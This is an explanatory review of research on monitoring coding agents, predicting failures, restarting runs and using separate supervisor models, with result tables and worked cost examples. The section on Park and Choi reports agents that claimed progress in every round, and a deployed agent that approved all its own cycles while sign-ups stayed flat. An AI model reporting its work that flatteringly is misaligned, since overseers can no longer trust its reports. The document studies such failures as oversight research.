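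Wang and colleagues also trained the monitor to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. They had run each task 11 times, so some tasks had both successes and failures. For those tasks, they paired the beginning of a successful run with the beginning of a failed one, cut at about the same stage, so that the monitor could not use the task's difficulty or the number of steps to tell them apart.

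The full training loss is

L = L(success) + 0.5 × L(progress) − 0.25 × log [1 / (1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋)))]

The first two terms apply the formula for outcome-trained reward models to the final result and the progress label. The last term is the pairwise formula for preference-trained reward models, where s₊ and s₋ are the monitor's scores for the successful and the failed run.

### Setting the alarm

The raw scores aren't probabilities, so Wang and colleagues calibrate them by fitting a curve to runs with known results. A second formula combines the calibrated score with the progress estimate and the share of the 100 steps used so far. A run that has made little progress late in its 100 steps therefore gets a higher probability of failure.

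The monitor ignores the first 20 steps. After that, each step with a probability above a threshold counts as a vote, and the program stops the run after a set number of votes, either in total or in a row. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the rule requires three votes in total, and steps 21 to 25 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The program stops the run after step 25. If the three votes had to be consecutive, the run would continue.

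Wang and colleagues searched for the combination of threshold and votes that catches the most failures without exceeding a chosen false alarm rate. The limit applies to whole runs, so checking a run repeatedly doesn't push the rate above it. They chose the settings using the same runs on which they report results, but the figures were nearly identical when they used separate runs for each.

### What stopping alone saves

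Wang and colleagues trained one monitor on Qwen3.6-27B's runs of 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tested it on 100 other tasks with four agents, running each task five times. The table compares its results at a 5% false alarm rate with those of an AgentStop predictor extended to check every step and a rule that uses only the number of steps.

| Agent | Failures caught | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by AgentStop | Tokens saved by step count |
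|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | – | 12.0% |

The monitor stopped 67 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs. Of those, 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded, so the share of tasks solved fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. The monitor stopped only 13% of the runs but saved 20% of the tokens, because failed runs tend to be long and the last steps of a long run use the most tokens. This is also why counting steps achieves more than half of the saving.

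At a 25% false alarm rate, the monitor caught 68% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and saved 49% of the tokens. Most users would not accept losing a quarter of the successes unless a second attempt could recover them.

### What the new run inherits

In a cold restart, the new agent begins from nothing and has to rediscover whatever the old one had learned. But Wang and colleagues noticed that passing on a long summary tended to lock the new agent into the old one's mistaken reasoning. Their restart method, Restart-Smart, therefore passes on only the changes to the code.

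It works like this:

1. After the alarm, the old run continues until its next edit, and then until five steps pass without another, so that the saved changes are less likely to be half-finished.
2. The program saves all the changes to existing files, leaving out any new files the agent created.
3. A new agent with the same model starts on the original code with a fresh budget and no record of the earlier conversation.
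4. The new agent gets commands to view, apply and remove the saved changes. A note warns that they may be right, incomplete or wrong, and tells the agent to reproduce the bug before trying them.

### Tasks solved after a restart

For this experiment, each agent had a monitor trained on its own runs.

| Agent and share solved alone | False alarm rate | Solved with saved edits | Extra tokens | Solved with cold restart | Extra tokens |
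|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 48.2% | 10% | 52.2% | 36.9% | 50.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 48.2% | 25% | 52.0% | 39.2% | 49.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 66.6% | 10% | 69.8% | 30.3% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 66.6% | 25% | 71.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, 62.2% | 10% | 65.2% | 20.5% | 64.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, 62.2% | 25% | 65.2% | 36.9% | 63.6% | 9.8% |

The extra token count is net of the savings from early stopping. Every gain with saved edits was statistically significant. The advantage over a cold restart was significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three agents combined, but not for either of the other two alone.

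The largest gain came from Qwen3.6-27B at a 25% false alarm rate, where the monitor stopped 114 runs that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded. Cold restarts turned 23 of the failures into successes but lost 22 of the successes, for a net gain of one. Restarts with saved edits rescued 33 failures and lost 7 successes, for a net gain of 26. Most of the advantage came from the runs stopped by false alarms, where the new agent could continue work that had been going well.

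Restarting raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by 5.2 points but used 43.8% more tokens, so each additional solved task took as many tokens as about 8.4 ordinary runs. At a 10% false alarm rate, the figure is 9.5. Wang and colleagues call the 10% setting more compute-efficient, which is true per additional solved task for Gemma4-31B (6.8 runs instead of 12.3) but not for Qwen3.6-27B. They did not test whether using the same tokens for complete second attempts and choosing between the results would produce as large a gain.

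"Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart" compared restarts with SWE-PRM, a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 advises the agent as it works. The share of tasks solved rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, though neither change was quite statistically significant.

### When a restart pays

As the first section showed, if the user will pay to finish only one run, restarting is better when the fresh run's higher chance of success is worth more than its extra cost.

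Suppose a success is worth 10 dollars. The current run has a 20% chance of success and would cost 80 cents to finish, while a fresh run would cost 1.20 dollars. Restarting costs 40 cents more, so it's the better choice only if the fresh run's chance of success is above 24%. At 50%, restarting is worth 2.60 dollars more than continuing, and at 22% it's worth 20 cents less.

Restarts can hurt even when the monitor predicts failure accurately. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that restarts triggered by a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the fresh runs succeed. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the monitor stops 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. If fresh runs never succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points. If they succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 0.45 × 0.8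 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35 points.

When a restart has to fit within the original budget, it also becomes less likely to succeed the longer the supervisor waits. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that, in one repair to the web framework Django, a restart's chance of success was 38% at step 15, 12% at step 28 and zero at step 60. Restart-Smart avoids this by giving the new run a fresh budget, which is one reason it uses so many tokens.

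When the agent can never solve a task, continuing and restarting both waste money, so the only good choice is to stop. If a complete run costs $1.20 and the alarm comes halfway through, stopping saves $0.60. Restarting and letting the second run finish brings the total to $1.80, which is $0.60 more than having no supervisor. Each further restart adds to the loss.

A supervisor can't know in advance that a task is impossible, but repeated failures are evidence of it. Suppose the agent can never solve 30% of tasks and solves the rest 60% of the time on each attempt. The first attempt has a 42% chance of success. After one failure the next attempt has a 29% chance, after two 16%, and after three 8%. If a run costs $1.20 and a success is worth $10, an attempt needs at least a 12% chance of success to be worthwhile, so the supervisor should give up after the third failure.

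### Hard tasks and bad runs

As the first section explained, a predictor can have a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two repairs to Django, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent completed one repair nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's average failure rate, using no information from the run itself. Of the 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, it orders 81 correctly, ties on the 18 from the same task and gets one wrong. Its AUROC is 0.90 overall but only 0.5 within each task.

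To remove the effect of task difficulty, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare each successful run only with failed runs by the same model on the same task. Such pairs hardly affect an ordinary AUROC, because they made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in the main collections of runs. Improving from guessing to perfect on these pairs alone would raise a monitor's ordinary AUROC by about 0.0003.

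Measured this way, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. For three Llama 3 models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, although the later figure covers only runs that lasted that long. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50. In another collection covering 17 models, the weakest model's failures were fairly predictable, with a score of 0.83, but the scores for the two strongest models were below 0.5.

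In a simulation with a fixed token budget for a set of tasks, stopping runs helped only once the score reached 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt helped much more. With 2 million tokens, an agent completed 162 tasks when it favoured those another model had often solved, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. Choosing tasks this way helps someone with a large batch, but not a user who needs one particular task done.

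The distinction matters even more for restarts. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard tasks, and succeeds in 90% of the easy runs and 10% of the hard ones. A supervisor stops 16 of the easy runs and 64 of the hard ones. Fresh attempts at those tasks would succeed about 21 times out of 80.

If the supervisor chose runs only by difficulty, about 21 of the 80 stopped runs would have succeeded if left to continue, the same number as after a restart, so restarting would gain nothing. If it recognised bad runs, stopping 70% of those that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, only 10 of the 80 would have succeeded if left to continue, so restarting would gain about 11 successes.

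### How much Fail-Fast knows about the run

Wang and colleagues' results allow the same comparison. A cold restart keeps only the task from the old run, so if the monitor were only detecting hard tasks, cold restarts would succeed about as often as the stopped runs would have. The percentages below are derived from the alarms' accuracy and the change in tasks solved.

| Agent | False alarm rate | Stopped runs that would have succeeded | Cold restarts that succeeded |
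|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 38% | 41% |

The differences are all positive but small, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. The monitor seems to detect a little about the run itself, some of which may just be its length. With saved edits, about 55% of Qwen3.6-27B's restarts succeeded at the 25% setting, so the edits mattered much more than the choice of which runs to stop. Restarting randomly chosen runs with their edits would show how much the monitor contributes, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

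Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor without the agent's recent steps. At a 5% false alarm rate, its catch rate barely changed for Qwen3.5-9B, from 39.8% to 39.0%, but fell from 30.5% to 22.8% for Qwen3.6-27B. They conclude that the alarms depend on the agent's behaviour. However, recent steps can also reveal how hard a task is, so the drop doesn't show that the monitor recognises bad runs.

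Training on pairs of runs from the same task is a sensible response to the objection, but the pairs help only if the two runs already differ in some detectable way. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC within tasks or results for a version trained without the pairs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor only on pairs from the same task, it reached an AUROC of 0.55 after five turns.

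In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Fail-Fast's monitor and tested it on 32,406 coding runs, scoring each run when its record reached 20,000 tokens. Among runs of the same task, the monitor's AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. They then used recorded runs to simulate cold restarts with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. Restarting the runs the monitor flagged solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number at random, but almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. Letting every run continue solved more tasks than either restart method and cost less.

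These results are strong evidence against early cold restarts within a fixed budget. They are weaker evidence about Restart-Smart, which can wait longer, keeps the edits and gives the new run a fresh budget.

### Precog-RM

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports much better prediction within tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Its model, Precog-RM, has an advantage over Fail-Fast because it can compare a run with earlier runs of the same task whose results are known.

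Precog-RM converts each action and observation into an embedding, and a small network combines these into a single point for the whole run. It averages the points of the successful earlier runs, and separately those of the failed ones. If a new run lies at distance *dₛ* from the success average and *d_f* from the failure average, then

P(success) = e^(−dₛ) / (e^(−dₛ) + e^(−d_f)).

A run at distance 1 from the success average and 2 from the failure average has a predicted 73% chance.

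Gill and colleagues tested it on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, using three models for each. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, but these figures are for complete runs, with about 33 labelled runs of the same task for comparison. With only four successful and four failed runs for comparison, AUROC averaged 0.92, 0.88 and 0.78 on the three benchmarks.

A version for unfinished runs stops a run only when it predicts success or failure with high confidence. At a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of the customer-service runs, predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, and saved 20% of the steps. For function calling, it stopped 37% of the runs, was correct for 90% of those, and saved 16% of the steps. On medical diagnosis, its accuracy was near chance, partly because the model's final diagnosis often depended on medical knowledge that didn't appear in the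 record.

So runs of the same task can differ in predictable ways, at least when the predictor has learned from labelled runs of that task. A user with a new task usually has no such runs. Precog-RM's tests also included no coding tasks, so they don't refute the findings about coding agents.

Reinforcement learning does supply such runs, because the agent attempts each training task many times. Gill and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on customer service, stopped runs whose outcome seemed clear, and used the predicted result as the reward. One setting cut training compute by 47.3%, using 16 runs of each task collected beforehand from another model. The trained agent succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before any. That loses about a fifth of the improvement from ordinary training, though they describe the performance as comparable.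 A more cautious setting saved 10.1% of the compute, and its agent succeeded 35.6% of the time.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from coding. It describes a method for ranking unfinished attempts at the same task, using criteria that it refines by comparing the attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the method saw at most 60 steps of each of eight attempts and closed about half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. Task difficulty can't explain this result, because all eight attempts were at the same task. But some of those runs may have finished within 60 steps, and the method needs several attempts to compare, whereas Fail-Fast has to judge a single run.

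## Does the supervisor have to be a separate model?

A developer could ask the agent to judge its own progress instead of using a supervisor. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this works badly, but they try different remedies. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi gave the supervisor information that the agent didn't have. In *StopLoss*, Liang and colleagues gave the supervisor less information than the agent had, but trained it to recognise failure.

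A supervisor can differ from the agent in its prompt, its model or its evidence. The developer can show the work to the same model in a new conversation, show it to another model, or check evidence from outside the run's record, such as a website's sales. Experiments so far suggest that outside evidence matters most when the record doesn't show whether the task succeeded. When the record does show this, a new conversation removes some bias, and another model helps mainly if it is a better judge.

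### An agent that always reported progress

Park and Choi had an agent edit the pages of a simulated website to get more visitors to sign up. Each run had six rounds. In each, the agent changed the pages and explained why the change should help, and a supervisor accepted or rejected the change. After a rejection, the program restored the previous version and gave the agent the reason.

A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the pages: whether they clearly asked the visitor to sign up, their size, their number of steps and their text length. It used the same simulated visitors in every round of a run, so chance couldn't make a good change look bad. The agent had no access to the simulator.

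The researchers compared three supervisors:

- **Self-report** accepted any edit that the agent justified.
- **An LLM judge**, stronger than the agent's model, read the agent's summary, the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can put visitors off.
- **Outside measurement** accepted a change only if the simulator counted more sign-ups.

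Each supervisor oversaw three runs, or 18 rounds. Ten of the 18 changes failed to help in each case, by coincidence.

| Supervisor | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful changes rejected | Average sign-ups at the end (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| LLM judge | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Outside measurement | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

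The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its claims couldn't show which changes had helped. In one run that relied on self-reports, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps and rewriting the landing page. It then added customer testimonials and an email box, which lowered sign-ups to 91. The supervisor accepted every change.

The bottom row has zeros because a supervisor that accepts only measured increases can't accept a decline. The judge's mistakes are more informative, but there are few of them. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would accept four or fewer bad ones about a third of the time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether this judge had any skill.

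A second task gives better evidence that the judge's problem was missing information. The agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a text of 40 to 80 words. On this task the same judge made no mistakes, while half of the changes accepted by self-report achieved nothing. On the sign-up task, the judge could detect that a page had grown but had no information on how much a larger page would deter visitors.

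Park and Choi conclude that a better judge is not enough when success depends on the outside world. That is plausible, but the simulator's rules were arbitrary, and a judge that knows real visitors well might do better on a real site. They reply that, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to help in live website tests.

With outside measurement, the agent also received the sign-up figures. When Park and Choi withheld them and returned only the verdict, the final average was 110.0, so the advantage seems to come from rejecting bad changes rather than from the extra feedback.

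A measurement can still reward the wrong thing. In one case, the judge was marked wrong for rejecting a change that raised the count by 7 by removing a step for verifying visitors. The judge's stated reason was that this would only add unverified sign-ups, and a site's owner might well agree. Real figures are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a supervisor that requires an increase after every change would reject some good changes.

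The idea came from one deployment on a consumer website, where an agent judged its own work for about six weeks and 61 cycles. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. When the developers added an outside check, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. But they also changed the criterion from new analysis to real results, so the switch could be due to either change or both. Park and Choi present the deployment only as the motivation for their experiment.

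### StopLoss: a small model trained to recognise failure

In *StopLoss*, Liang and colleagues trained separate monitors with 7 to 8 billion parameters and left the agent unchanged, although the paper's subtitle is *Teaching Agents to Predict Failure and Stop Early*. Each monitor receives the number of steps so far and the agent's last three actions with their results, but not the task description.

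The training data came from GPT-family agents' runs on 4,867 coding tasks. Every excerpt from a failed run had the label "abort". Excerpts from successful runs had the label "continue", except at the last two steps, where the label was "deliver". The failure score compares the probabilities the monitor assigns to these three answers:

score = P(abort) / [P(continue) + P(deliver) + P(abort)]

If the probabilities are 30% for "continue", 5% for "deliver" and 15% for "abort", the score is 0.30. The main version averages the scores of five monitors. It checks after step 5 and every third step after that, and stops the run when the average reaches a threshold set in advance on successful runs.

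Liang and colleagues compared StopLoss with LLM judges that read the same excerpts. For each agent, one judge was the agent's own model, and the table also includes the strongest judge from the same developer. The AUROC compares excerpts at similar levels of spending, and the cost includes the cost of the supervisor.

| Agent and benchmark | Supervisor | AUROC | Successes lost | Failures caught | Change in cost per success |
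|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | StopLoss | 0.62 | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.60 | 9.2% | 14.3% | +8.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 8.2% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | StopLoss | 0.56 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 2.5% | 3.0% | +10.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 4.3% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, part of SWE-bench Pro | StopLoss | 0.61 | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
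| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.64 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 13.2% | 29.0% | +59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, part of SWE-bench Pro | StopLoss | 0.58 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 16.8% | 23.6% | −29.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 4.7% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

StopLoss predicted failure no better than the agent's own model, except in the first group, where it was slightly better, but it was much cheaper. Luna's 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $28.44, and checking them cost $33.20 with Sol, $4.18 with Luna and $0.44 with StopLoss. Training helped the small model, whose AUROC on these runs had been 0.49.

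Every supervisor received the same evidence, so the differences come mainly from the models. Opus 5 was much better than Sonnet at judging Sonnet's runs. But Opus 5 is also a stronger model, and Liang and colleagues didn't test a strong judge from another developer, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet was biased towards its own work.

Cost per success makes StopLoss look better than it would to most users. The figure falls whenever

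*g* > *m* + *r*

where *g* is the share of the agent's spending that stopping avoids, *m* is the supervisor's cost as a share of that spending, and *r* is the share of successes lost. This treats a lost success as if it were worth only what an average success costs, which for Luna on SWE-bench Verified was about 9 cents. StopLoss correctly stopped six of those runs and wrongly stopped three, for a net saving of about $1.50. A user would therefore come out ahead only if a completed repair were worth less than about 50 cents.

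On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 of Luna's runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. For Sonnet on the same benchmark, using Opus 5 instead of StopLoss cost more in total but left 102 successful runs rather than 98.

The excerpts show the code the agent is working on, so some of StopLoss's modest accuracy may also come from recognising hard tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same of Fail-Fast's monitor.

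### The same model in a new conversation

The cheapest way to separate a supervisor from the agent is to use the same model with a different prompt. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference by asking models to repair software from SWE-bench and then rate the repair's correctness from 0 to 10.

When a model rated its own repair in a new conversation, where the repair appeared in the user's message, its AUROC was 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model gave the rating in the same reply as the repair, and 0.92 when it gave the rating in its next reply. These scores were lower mostly because the model rated incorrect repairs higher. Giving it more room to reason did not consistently help.

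Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when they took work by another model or a person and presented it in the conversation as the reviewing model's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work.

Stating outright that the model had written the work did not cause the bias either. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Some raised the scores of work labelled as their own, some lowered the scores of the other work, and most did both. Without labels, the apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain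 the disagreement. A developer can avoid bias from labels by not telling the judge which model did the work.

A new conversation removes a bias but doesn't make the model a good judge. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate reviewer agent that used the same model as the first agent and could read the code but not run it. The reviewer estimated the chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One version reviewed the finished repair in the ordinary way, and another was told to look for bugs first.

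| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug search | AUROC before the run | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These AUROCs are far below Khullar and colleagues' 0.99, probably because the good and bad repairs in their test were easier to tell apart. Estimates made before the run, from the task and the code alone, were slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished repair, though the difference could be due to chance. In one case, a reviewer first gave the agent a 45% chance of succeeding at a task because it would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a repair that looked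 plausible but failed.

The bug search made the estimates less optimistic, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about equally for good and bad repairs. Correcting the ordinary estimates for their average error would have worked better. For the other two models, the bug search lowered the estimates more when the repair was bad, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. The bug search also cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

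A supervisor has to judge runs before they finish, and the results for this were also poor. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through a run, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. It fell slightly more for successful runs than for failed ones. A supervisor that stopped runs when this estimate fell would have stopped many successful runs.

### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

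If the supervisor and the agent share a misconception, the supervisor will approve the agent's error even in a new conversation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 37 open models on problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

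The researchers measured each checker's gain, which is the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and the checker approves 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the approved answers are correct, for a gain of 19 points. If the checker shares more of the agent's misconceptions and approves 70% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

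Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one approved the other's mistakes. The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of answers from two older families.

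Shared misconceptions may not explain the whole difference. A strong model tends to make mistakes on hard problems, where they are difficult to detect. Its partners from other families include weak models, whose mistakes are easier to detect and which have more room for improvement. The test also used single answers rather than agents' runs.

In a small comparison of coding agents on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's. GPT's average estimates were 74% for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's were 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, so its higher estimate for its own repairs may not show a preference for its own work. Both judges may have recognised the better agent. Neither judged the other's repairs more accurately than its own.

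Models from different families still share some mistakes. For 87% of the tasks, GPT, Gemini and Claude agreed before the run on whether it would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. All three were too optimistic, so a vote among them would have been too. When they searched finished repairs for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

### Training the agent to give up

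Developers can also train the agent to decide when to stop. Ordinary training gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same reward, so it doesn't teach the model to give up. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models that gives 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Models rarely refuse on their own, so the researchers create examples of refusals by taking failed attempts, keeping the reasoning and replacing the final answer with a refusal.

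If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, an answer with a chance *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), so the model should refuse when *p* is below 50%. That threshold is too cautious for many agents, since a run can be worth finishing with a 10% chance of success. A penalty of about 0.11 instead of 1 would lower the threshold to 10%.

*CaRT* (2025) trains an agent to decide when it has asked enough questions to attempt a task. The training signal at each point is how often the agent would succeed if it stopped asking there, so it can learn when another question is no longer worthwhile. Both methods avoid the cost of a second model, but they require training the agent's own model, which users of closed models often can't do.

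### How Claude Code decides that a goal is met

At least one widely used coding agent has a second model decide when to stop. In Claude Code, made by Anthropic, the agent normally stops when it judges the work done. If the user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", it works like this:

1. Claude starts a turn with the condition as its instruction.
2. When the turn ends, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which the user can change.
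3. The small model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason: not yet met, met or impossible.
4. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the goal, and the program records it as achieved or failed.

A separate rule stops the loop if Claude keeps replying to the small model for several turns without using a tool. The program then warns the user and leaves the goal in place. It skips the check while a background command is running, so a long software build doesn't cause repeated verdicts. After 30 minutes, it prompts Claude to read the command's output and decide whether to keep waiting.

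The small model has a different prompt from Claude's and is usually a different model, but its only evidence is the conversation. It can't run commands or open files, so it can confirm that the tests passed only if Claude ran them and the output appears there. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a measurable result and state how Claude should prove it. This kind of check suits tasks like Park and Choi's five requirements better than a goal such as more sign-ups, unless Claude retrieves the actual figures.

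Users can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but this isn't a hard cap, because Claude reports the number of turns and the small model judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. For a more reliable check, users can set up a Stop hook that runs an ordinary script after every turn. The script can run the tests itself or query the website's database instead of relying on Claude's report.
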